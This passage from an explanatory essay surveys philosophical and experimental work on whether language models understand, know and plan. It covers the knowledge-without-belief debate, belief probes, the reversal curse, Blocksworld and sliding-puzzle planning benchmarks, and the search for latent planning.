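Mondorf and colleagues found a similar kind of structure in Qwen as it read their grid puzzles. Its activations grouped the puzzles mainly by the operation applied to the objects, such as changing their colour or moving them, and less by the concept the puzzle was meant to test, such as "inside and outside". Two puzzles with the same operation were closer together than two with different operations 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The result barely changed when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. They did not test whether Qwen relies on these groupings to solve the puzzles.

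### Which account each finding supports

None of these experiments shows which account of understanding is correct. They show how far particular models meet the standard that each account sets.

On the ability account, the models partly understood many things. GPT-4's results on the stricter false-belief test are evidence of understanding, but the models' failures to use concepts they had defined correctly, to solve all ten grids and to cope with detours count against it. Ability comes in degrees, so on this account a newer model that did all these things reliably would understand more.

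The strongest evidence for the internal-model account is the Llama model's record of characters' beliefs, because changing the record changed the model's answers. The directions for possible and impossible events are weaker evidence. The Manhattan and orbit experiments are evidence against the account for the networks they tested, and they show that good performance is not enough to establish that another system has an internal model.

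The human-process account has less support. The directions that Lepori and colleagues found match people's judgements, but may not match how people reach them. Claude's rule about rare colours is evidence that it used a different process from people on that puzzle. The errors in the Potemkin study would also be evidence of a different process if people do not make them.

None of these results is evidence about whether a model has experiences. The models scored lower when they saw pictures, but they often named the right rule from the picture and then got the grid wrong. That is a problem with seeing and drawing, which a person with poor eyesight can also have, so the lower scores don't support the embodied version of the experience account.

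## Whether correct answers amount to knowledge

Knowing a fact usually takes less than understanding a subject. Someone can know that Queen Elizabeth I died in 1603 but understand nothing about Tudor politics. A language model might likewise know facts about subjects it doesn't understand. It's unclear whether a quiz could reveal which facts it knows, because philosophers disagree about what correct answers show even when a person gives them.

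### Radford's examinee

In "Knowledge—By Examples" (1966), Colin Radford describes a French Canadian named Jean who sincerely says that he knows no English history. When Tom quizzes him, Jean thinks he is guessing, but he gets many of the dates right, including the year of Elizabeth's death. He had learned them once and forgotten doing so. Radford concludes that Jean knew the date without believing it.

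According to Ambardekar's *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, most philosophers who study knowledge think it obvious that knowing something involves believing it. David Armstrong replied to Radford that Jean's case is too unclear to test a theory of knowledge. Radford answered that perhaps it is clear, and that other philosophers had learned the standard theory from too few examples.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tried a similar case on passers-by at a university. Kate has studied the date of Elizabeth's death, but she panics in the last minute of an exam and writes "1603", thinking it is a guess. When 30 people were asked whether Kate knew the date, 87 per cent said yes. When 30 others were asked whether she believed it, only 37 per cent said yes. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the people in them would say that she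 knew the date and deny that she believed it. The wording matters, though, because 77 per cent said yes when asked whether she "thought" Elizabeth died in 1603. The survey shows that Radford's verdict comes naturally to many people, but it doesn't show that the verdict is correct.

A student who had never studied the date and really did guess would get the same mark as Kate, but the two differ in where their answers came from.

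### What a test can establish

On the standard analysis, a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Some philosophers replace justification with reliability, and most add that the belief must not be true by luck.

A test can show that an answer is true, provided the answer key is right. It can also all but rule out lucky guessing. The chance of correctly guessing ten four-option questions in a row is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million.

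Another kind of luck is harder to exclude. In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that a justified belief can be true by accident. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, give a well-known example. A man sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep, and so believes there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden behind the dog. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, yet he doesn't seem to know that there is a sheep in the field.

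A language model could give a correct answer by luck. Suppose its training text includes a page from 2019 that names a town's mayor. She lost the 2021 election and won the job back in 2025, but the training text mentions neither election. If someone now asks who the mayor is, the model gives the right name only because she happened to win again. Repeating the question won't reveal the problem, but asking who was mayor in 2022 might.

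Tests are best at measuring reliability. According to reliabilism, a theory that Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say why the process is reliable. If a model correctly answers 97 per cent of a fair sample of geography questions, that is direct evidence that it is reliable on them. But a particular question belongs to many classes. The model might correctly answer 99 per cent of questions about national capitals and 40 per cent of questions about village mayors, so its reliability on "Who is the mayor of this capital?" depends on how we classify the question.

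Two cases suggest that reliability isn't enough for knowledge. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thinks it is irrational for Norman to believe this, because as far as Norman can tell it is only a hunch. Keith Lehrer later imagined Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon secretly implants a device that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from. Lehrer denies that he knows the temperature, because he has no idea that the thoughts are correct.

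A reliabilist can agree that Norman lacks knowledge and add the condition that a person must not ignore good reasons to doubt a belief. Norman ignored good reasons to distrust sudden convictions about distant events. A similar condition could be tested in models. Models invent facts more often on obscure topics, so a model that took this into account would be less confident on those topics. If its confidence matched its accuracy from topic to topic, it would be less like Norman, though a defender of BonJour would still ask what reasons it had for each answer.

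Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that models have reasons for their answers. If someone asks ChatGPT whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, it can cite the band's sound, its lyrics and the groups it inspired. It is harder to find a reason for its answer that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. They doubt that the model learned this by being told it in the training text, because it couldn't yet understand English at that stage. They suggest instead that its trained tendency to answer "Ulaanbaatar" is evidence that the answer is correct, much as a native speaker's feeling that a sentence is grammatical is evidence that it is.

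The comparison with grammar is weaker than it looks, because speakers' judgments largely determine whether a sentence is grammatical, but what people write does not make Ulaanbaatar the capital of Mongolia. What people write may still be a reliable guide to capitals, and then the question is again whether reliability is enough for knowledge, as in Norman's case.

Someone who has checked a thermometer against others can learn the temperature from it, though the thermometer knows nothing. Similarly, a person could gain knowledge from a model with a good record of correct answers, whether or not the model itself had knowledge. Truetemp differs from a thermometer because he has beliefs about the temperature. So even a reliabilist has to ask whether a model believes its answers.

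### What could count as a belief in a model

Knowledge might require a stable disposition to give the same answer however the question is worded. A model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg", doesn't seem to have a settled belief about which city is the capital. Fierro and colleagues use this example to illustrate the inconsistency researchers have found in models. Further questions can reveal a stable disposition, so on this view a good enough behavioural test could establish belief.

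How much stability should the test require? Fierro and colleagues formalize a strict standard based on the work of the philosopher Crispin Sartwell. A model believes p in the strict sense if

- it believes p;
- it believes every q that follows from p;
- it believes nothing that implies not-p.

The researchers tested whether Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, knows that platypuses are mammals. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the strict standard for knowledge. When asked to explain step by step, it gave correct reasons and noted that platypuses lack some typical mammalian features. The researchers therefore count it as knowing under the definition that requires justified true belief. It also passes a looser version of the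 strict standard, which requires only beliefs that are probably right on relevant matters.

The strict verdict on Llama is unfair. A zoologist who knows about the platypus might still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't. No person meets the second requirement either, because it would require anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem that follows from them.

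The other candidate is an internal representation that causes the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, prefer to look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on models. To find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, an economist can offer them a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can read and alter every activation in a model, which they can't do with a brain.

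Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. It should be coherent, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" are represented as equivalent. It should be uniform, working the same way for claims about cities as for claims about numbers. Finally, the model should use it to produce its answers.

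High accuracy can be misleading. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small programs called probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The probes did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein then added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently detected something that was correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

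A causal intervention can test whether a model uses a representation as a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. A researcher finds the activations that seem to mark "umbrellas keep people dry" as true and shifts them towards "false". If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using the representation as a belief. This is stronger evidence than another correct answer about umbrellas, because it tests what causes the answer.

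Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking inside a model can settle whether it is reasoning. They imagine a speaker who builds sentences by rough shortcuts, which a grammar checker in another part of the brain occasionally corrects. The speaker is following the rules of grammar, although a scan taken while they talk would show only the shortcuts. So a model may be reasoning even if we don't find the expected steps inside it. They also warn that a part of a network that responds to pictures of dogs' snouts may not represent snouts. Both points are fair, but the second applies mainly to evidence about what activates a part of the network, and has less force when changing that part also changes the answers in the predicted way.

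### Two views of what we say about chatbots

People say that ChatGPT knows the capital of France. Cappelen and Dever hold that such statements are literally true. The part of their argument that concerns knowledge is:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them.
2. If something can be relied on to answer many different questions about a topic correctly, it knows things about the topic.
3. Anything that knows things also believes them.
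4. So ChatGPT knows and believes things.

They extend the chain to intentions, goals and reasoning, and conclude that models are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents". They offer premises 2 and 3 as good evidence rather than as definitions, so Block's look-up machine and Searle's room don't refute these premises. Jean's case is awkward for premise 3, but it could be an exception to a rule that usually holds. They add that teachers give tests because right answers indicate knowledge, and that refusing without a reason to draw the same inference about a model is special pleading.

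A model's correct answers may not amount to knowledge, because the model may have been trained on the test questions and may fail on variations that a student would find easy. Cappelen and Dever also treat Premise 1 as a plain observation, but the word "understands" in it already assumes what they want to show. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts their complaint that traditional philosophical theories assume a human speaker, but also holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphizing assumptions. If so, an observer's impression that a chatbot understands needs independent support.

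The computer scientist Murray Shanahan took the opposite view in 2022. He argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". His case can be put like this:

1. A bare language model is trained only to represent which words are likely to follow which.
2. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.
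3. Believing something about the world requires being able to check it against the world, which a bare model cannot do.
4. So a bare model has no knowledge or beliefs about the world.

The second premise is true, since a person who had memorized a page in an unknown alphabet could know which word came next without knowing what any of the words meant. But Herrmann and Levinstein object to inferring what a model represents from how it was trained. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and people still keep track of the truth because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might similarly represent where Burundi is because this helps it predict text.

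Cappelen and Dever answer the third premise by arguing that being told things is a way of being in contact with the world. Someone who only ever heard reports could still check one against another. This seems right, and many current systems can also search the web or look at photographs, so Shanahan's conclusion about bare models doesn't directly apply to them. But a version of his worry remains. "True" and "widely believed" coincide for most statements that researchers use to test probes, so a representation that looks like a belief might only record what people commonly write. Testing probes on popular misconceptions would help separate truth from common belief, especially if the training text didn't explicitly correct those misconceptions.

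In 2024, Fierro and colleagues surveyed philosophers and computer scientists on whether language models know things in practice. Among philosophers, 54 per cent said no and 11 per cent said yes. Computer scientists were split, with 31 per cent saying no and 34 per cent yes. The survey was small, with about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, and models have improved since.

### A's mother and B's child

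Suppose a model answers "B" when asked "Who is A's mother?" but can't answer "Who is B's child?" According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual view is that knowing who someone is means knowing a fact about a particular person. On this view, knowing who A's mother is means knowing that B is A's mother. But that is the same fact as that A is B's child, so the model seems both to know it and not to know it.

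Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found this pattern in GPT-4. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79 per cent of the time. When they took the resulting 1,573 child-parent pairs and asked for the child of each parent, GPT-4 succeeded on only 33 per cent, even though it had ten tries at each question and needed only one right answer.

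Celebrities are an imperfect test, because far more is written about them than about their parents. So the researchers also trained models on invented facts, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". When the description came first in training, the largest GPT-3 model supplied the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the name came first, the model never supplied the right name from the description, and gave it no higher probability than a random name.

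The models could infer "B is A" when a prompt contained "A is B", so they were not simply unable to follow the logic. In some later experiments, models could also pick an answer from a list when they couldn't produce it unaided. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to the order of words in training rather than to an inability to grasp inverse relations, and reports that training on both orders largely removes it. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues had already reduced the problem in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by also training models on reversed text. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues raised a small model's success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50 per cent by changing its training data. The reversal curse is therefore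 not a fixed limit on language models, and GPT-4's score in 2023 is weak evidence about current ones.

The accounts of knowledge still give different verdicts on the example. A reliabilist can say that the model knows the answer to the first question, if it is reliable about celebrities' mothers, but has no reliable way to reach the same fact starting from the mother. On the strict standard for belief, the model doesn't even know that B is A's mother, because it fails to believe something that follows from that. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards allow a middle verdict, that the model's state is less like a belief than it would be if its answers to the two questions were consistent.

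Cappelen and Dever warn against concluding from poor performance that a system has no mind, so they could grant that the model knows who A's mother is but has trouble recalling it. Many people who know the alphabet also need a moment to say which letter comes before Q. Radford credited Jean with knowing his dates even though Jean needed prompts to produce them. On Shanahan's account, a system that has learned which words follow which should fail in this way. But that explanation is incomplete if models also grasp inverse relations, as the 2026 experiments suggest.

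If a belief is an internal representation, how the model stores the fact matters. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models whose training had improved their answers to reversed questions. They found little sign of a single representation that served both directions. The models seemed to store "A's mother is B" and "B's child is A" as separate entries.

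A model that stores "A's mother is B" and "B's child is A" as separate entries could pass a test that asked about both and still lack the single belief that a person would have. Researchers might detect the difference by changing the model's answer to "Who is A's mother?" from B to C. A model with one belief should then also stop calling A the child of B, but a model with two separate entries might not.

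## Valid plans and the processes that can produce them

A short program can check whether a plan works, while people can argue about whether a model knows a date or understands a canal lock. Planning is therefore one of the clearest tests of what language models can do, but a much poorer test of how they do it, because very different processes can produce the same plan.

### What counts as a valid plan

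A planning task has an initial state, a goal and a set of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action is possible, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Computer scientists usually write tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL description has one part for the rules of a domain, such as parcel delivery, and another for the objects, initial state and goal of a particular task.

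Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give a formal definition. Let γ(s, a) be the state that follows when someone takes action a in state s. It is undefined if the preconditions of a are false in s. Starting from the initial state s₀, the actions a₁, a₂, ..., a_T form a valid plan if

s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t) is defined for every t from 1 to T, and s_T meets the goal

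VAL, a standard program for checking plans, applies a plan's actions in order. It rejects the plan if an action's precondition is false or if the final state doesn't meet the goal.

### Three ways to write the same plan

In Blocksworld, a popular test domain, a hand moves blocks around on a table, one at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down, unstack one from another block, or stack one on another. To unstack C from A, for example, the hand must be empty, C must be on A, and nothing may be on C. Afterwards the hand holds C, and nothing is on A.

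Suppose that C is on A and that B stands next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan is valid:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

A search program would start with the two possible first actions, unstacking C and picking up B. It would work out the state after each one, list the actions possible from there, and continue until it reached the goal. Three blocks allow only 22 states, counting those in which the hand holds a block, so this takes almost no time. If the program tries shorter sequences first, it finds this plan, because no other valid plan has six actions or fewer.

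Someone else could follow a fixed rule of putting every block on the table and then building the goal tower from the bottom up. They would produce the same six actions without comparing alternatives. The rule works for any number of blocks n and takes at most 4(n − 1) actions, because at most n − 1 blocks have to come down, at most n − 1 have to go up, and each move takes two actions.

A third solver could remember the plan. Textbooks have used this problem for decades under the name "Sussman anomaly", so a language model's training data probably contains the solution many times.

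A checker accepts the plan in all three cases, since it receives only the list of actions. A different starting position can distinguish the processes. If B is already on C and A is on the table, search gives a plan of two actions, picking up A and stacking it on B. The fixed rule first takes B down and puts it back, for a total of six actions. Someone who recites the old plan fails at the first action, because C is no longer on A. Plan length can therefore be a process measure, though not a conclusive one, since a slightly better rule would leave B where it is and also produce the two-action plan.

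### The verdict that models cannot plan

For several years, the evidence suggested that language models could not plan. The best-known defenders of this view were Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT models on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. After seeing one worked example, GPT-4 solved 206 of them (34 per cent). Asking it to write out the state before and after each action raised this only to 36 per cent, still substantially below the rate for people.

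The researchers thought that models were good at knowing which actions are available, but not at ordering them so that none undoes or blocks another. This would explain why a model could write a plausible wedding plan, which readers judge leniently, and still fail at a problem with five blocks. The researchers attributed the difficulty with ordering partly to models being unable to do combinatorial search, which means working through the possible combinations of actions.

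Researchers also changed the names of the actions and conditions in the problems. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) prints the original and renamed rules side by side. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and the condition that the hand is empty becomes "harmony". GPT-4 solved 26 of the 600 problems with misleading names like these, and 12 when the names were random strings.

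Renaming leaves the structure of a task unchanged. If someone takes a valid plan and swaps in the new names, the result is a valid plan for the renamed task, and a planning program does equally well on both. *PlanBench* (2022), updated after GPT-4's release, concluded that the model's successes were more likely due to pattern matching than to reasoning. The argument is:

1. A system that reasons from the stated rules does about as well whatever the names are.
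2. GPT-4 does far worse when the names change.
3. So GPT-4 was not reasoning from the stated rules.

The first premise is too strong, because a person who plans well might still make mistakes if "attack" meant picking up a block. A lower score after renaming shows that the original names helped the model, but they could have helped it either to remember solutions or just to follow the rules. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed Blocksworld's terms step by step and found that a model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5 to 40 per cent. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed and impossible actions. Both explanations fit that result. Recall better explains a failure described in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, where a trained model tended to ignore the renamed rules and write ordinary Blocksworld actions.

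Success after renaming is easier to interpret. A model that still solves the tasks does not depend on familiar names, although it may be following a fixed rule, such as unstacking everything, that works whatever the blocks are called. For a long time, ordinary language models did not succeed on renamed problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that they did as badly on them as when the benchmark first came out. The first models trained to write long reasoning traces, such as OpenAI's o1, did much better, but according to Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues they were still unreliable on larger and renamed problems.

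### Models against planning programs

More recent results from the best models have overturned this conclusion. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. Some were very large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The planning programs had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

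Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for the best planning program, Scorpion Maidu. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA, a planning program researchers often use for comparison. Progress had been fast. GPT-3.5 solved none, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2025, solved 20.

The researchers then replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks and GPT-5 solved 152, while GPT-4.1 solved none.

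| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | Did Gemini recognise the renamed domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | yes |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | yes |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | yes |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | yes |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | no |
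| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | no |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | no |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | no |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | |

A lead of 11 tasks is too small to show that Gemini is the better planner in general. Each system did better in four of the eight domains, so a different mix of domains could have reversed the order. The comparison also doesn't account for computing power. The planning programs often need only seconds on one processor core, while the models need large clusters of graphics chips. But the results do show that language models can now write valid plans.

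Gemini's reasoning traces show that it regularly recognised four of the domains despite their random names. It identified Sokoban, for instance, from the grid and the way the boxes moved, and could then have used whatever it had read about Sokoban. But renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven both in these domains (from 104 to 97) and in the four that its traces never identified (from 141 to 134). Recognition therefore explains little of its success, unless it also recognised domains without mentioning them in the trace. Some of the losses may not reflect a lack of ability, because Gemini wrote much longer traces for the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

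### When a rule is enough

None of this shows which process produced the plans. In Blocksworld, Gemini's traces often describe a fixed rule of putting every block on the table and then building the stacks. A long plan isn't necessarily difficult to find. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 actions for Miconic, where a lift takes passengers to their floors. Serving passengers one at a time takes at most four actions each (travel, let the passenger in, travel, let the passenger out), so a solver that considered only the next passenger could write a plan of that length.

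Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked whether Gemini 3 Pro's Blocksworld plans were as short as possible. In most of their problems, each block that the goal tower needs comes from a different tower, and its bottom block is already on the table. Removing a block from on top of a goal block takes two actions, and so does placing each goal block after the first. If there are k goal blocks, and d(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, the shortest plan has

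2 × (sum of d(b) over all goal blocks) + 2 × (k − 1)

actions. With three goal blocks that have 0, 2 and 3 blocks on top of them, that is 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14.

Gemini's plans stayed close to this minimum in problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA had difficulty at about 25. Bohnet and colleagues describe the valid plans as optimal, but they also report that Gemini solved about 58 per cent of these problems and only 21 per cent optimally, so many of the valid plans must have been longer than necessary.

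The formula shows that these problems don't require search, even though the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of blocks. Clearing each goal block and then stacking it gives the shortest plan. A program that receives only the PDDL isn't given this rule and has to search, so a model that has learned or found the rule can beat it without searching.

In a harder variant, each tower contained two goal blocks, so clearing one could interfere with placing the other. Gemini solved about as many problems as before, but only 10 per cent optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent too long. Bohnet and colleagues infer that the model relies on the clear-and-stack procedure and uses a less efficient one when clear-and-stack doesn't fit the problem. The procedure does not seem to depend on the idea of a block, because the model also found optimal plans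 when the researchers rewrote the problems as abstract operations on a graph, though it began to fail sooner.

### Sliding puzzles

Models did much worse on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 grid until they are in order. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models without tools on 50 of these puzzles. With plain instructions, GPT-5 solved 8 per cent on its first attempt. With a prompt that demonstrated a simple search, it solved 30 per cent, which rose to 68 per cent with feedback and up to three more attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only one puzzle on a first attempt. It failed mostly by making impossible moves, which suggests it had lost track of the board.

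The researchers then removed that difficulty by listing the legal moves and asking for one move at a time. No model solved any puzzle, and GPT-5 returned to an earlier position every time. This set-up made planning harder in another way, because the models saw only the current board, the legal moves and their previous move. They could not carry a plan forward or check which positions they had already visited. Still, a solver that worked out the shortest solution at every turn and played the first move of that solution would never have repeated a position. Evidently none of the models did this reliably.

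GPT-5 did better on the competition tasks partly because the scoring was more lenient. Schepanowski and Ling ended an attempt as soon as a position occurred twice, while VAL accepts a plan with detours as long as it reaches the goal. The tasks also differ. GPT-5 did especially well in Childsnack and Spanner, where a solver can repeat the same few actions. In the 8-puzzle, putting one tile in place often displaces another, and one mistake about the board can spoil every later move.

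The strongest newer models no longer fail in this way. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested models on 4-by-4 puzzles, some with blocked squares, and asked for the whole solution in one response. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved all 320 main puzzles in each of three trials, including those that need at least 40 moves. They also solved all 80 harder puzzles, which needed 50 or 60 moves. Weaker models still struggled, and Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in only 56 per cent of the main trials.

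The solutions were seldom the shortest possible, although the prompt asked for that. On the main puzzles, only 27 per cent of Astra's solutions were the shortest, and on the harder set they averaged 71 extra moves. Cheng and Ling had chosen puzzles with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place, so a solver that made only such moves would have needed no extra ones. Astra must therefore often have moved tiles away from their places, as people do when they fill in the puzzle row by row. It could have been following a method like that, or it could have searched and accepted the first solution it found.

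### Two planning abilities

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that planning in language models depends on two separate abilities. Operational reasoning is working out which actions are possible in a particular state and what they would change. Structural enumeration is working out what can or must happen across all possible sequences of actions, such as whether a given fact could ever become true.

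They gave 11 open-weight models 1,040 questions about planning tasks and looked for the statistical model that best accounted for the right and wrong answers. In the one they chose,

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ turns each difference into a probability. The formula multiplies the two probabilities, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95 per cent chance of getting one part right and a 20 per cent chance of getting the other right has a 19 per cent chance of answering correctly.

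Larger models and longer traces improved operational reasoning but hardly affected structural enumeration. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of what was reachable, its accuracy on one set of questions about reachability rose from 57 to 70 per cent. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, often because the program encoded the task wrongly. These results support the distinction between operational reasoning and structural enumeration, though it is less clear that there are exactly two abilities. Statistical models that assumed three or four abilities predicted unseen answers slightly better but were more complex. The largest language models in the study had 27 billion weights, so leading models may not share the weakness in enumeration.

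This does not conflict with the results of Corrêa and colleagues, who asked for whole plans. Someone who follows the unstacking rule has to avoid impossible actions, but never needs to consider everything that could happen. The weakness should matter more when no plan exists, because following a rule for building towers does not show whether a plan exists. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten unsolvable tasks in a set of 50, and the systems they tested identified these as unsolvable in under 10 per cent of attempts. On the solvable tasks, the best set-up succeeded 78 per cent of the time when it wrote the whole plan in advance. When systems acted step by step, and one impossible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40 per cent, even though they could have worked out the whole plan first and then carried it out. Some of the models were already old, so these figures may understate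 what current ones can do.

### What makes it planning

Corrêa and colleagues think the question of whether language models can plan is nearly settled, because the best models reach goals in new problems about as reliably as planning programs. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also define planning by behaviour, but they set more requirements, including that a system detect when a goal is impossible. Behavioural definitions are easy to test and apply equally to people and machines.

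Others hold that planning means considering alternatives and their consequences. On this view, a solver that only applies the unstacking rule does not plan, however many towers it builds. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), which found that models look less far ahead than people in a board game, attributes a stronger claim to Kambhampati and his colleagues:

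1. Planning requires systematic search and backtracking.
2. A system that produces text one token after another cannot search systematically or backtrack.
3. So language models cannot plan.

The second premise was more plausible before models wrote long reasoning traces. A model cannot delete a token, but it can write that a line of play fails and then return to an earlier choice. It might also work out part of a plan without writing it down. But the answer does not always come from the written search. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model that played noughts and crosses and wrote out how a move would force a win. The move was the best available, but the trace misdescribed the board. Looking ahead from the wrong position is an unreliable way to find the right move, so something else probably produced the move.

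Another problem with the first premise is that people often plan by rule or habit. A courier who always delivers the nearest parcel first is planning a route, even without comparing it with others. A defender of the premise can reply that the courier could consider alternatives if, say, a bridge were closed. That reasonably distinguishes a habitual planner from a stored table of plans, but it makes planning a capacity that someone may have without using it on a given occasion.

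A rule can also come from considering alternatives. Whoever first saw that unstacking everything always works had to think through the consequences for all Blocksworld problems at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 renamed Spanner tasks, apparently without recognising the domain. If it used a rule there, it probably had to work one out from the definitions it was given, which is closer to planning in the demanding sense than repeating a rule from a textbook.

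The two definitions also agree when the problems are hard enough. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) explains that no fast rule can solve every task without search in a domain where planning is NP-hard, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, including many that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Sokoban is at least that hard, so a system that reliably solved any Sokoban puzzle would have to search in some way. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, and a simple rule may have been enough for those.

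## Whether models plan internally before they write

A language model writes one token at a time, but it may represent later tokens before it writes them. For example, when it starts a line of verse, its activations could already represent the word that will end the line. If the model uses that representation to choose the words in between, it is planning in a modest sense, though some people would use "planning" only for comparing alternative courses of action.

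### A predictable future is not a plan

Researchers have looked for hidden plans by training probes to predict, from a model's current activations, a word it will write several tokens later. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a successful probe is not enough to show planning. For example, if a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could easily predict from its activations at 4 that it will write 10 three numbers later. But the model only has to add 2 each time, and the 10 plays no part in its choice of 6.

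Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that

1. causes the model to produce that word or idea, at least two tokens ahead (forward planning);
2. causes the model to write words that prepare for it (backward planning).

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Texas", and its activations already represent Austin. If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, the first condition is met. The second condition is probably not met, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

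Both conditions are about causes, so testing them requires a causal intervention.

### The rabbit

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that it had improvised, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

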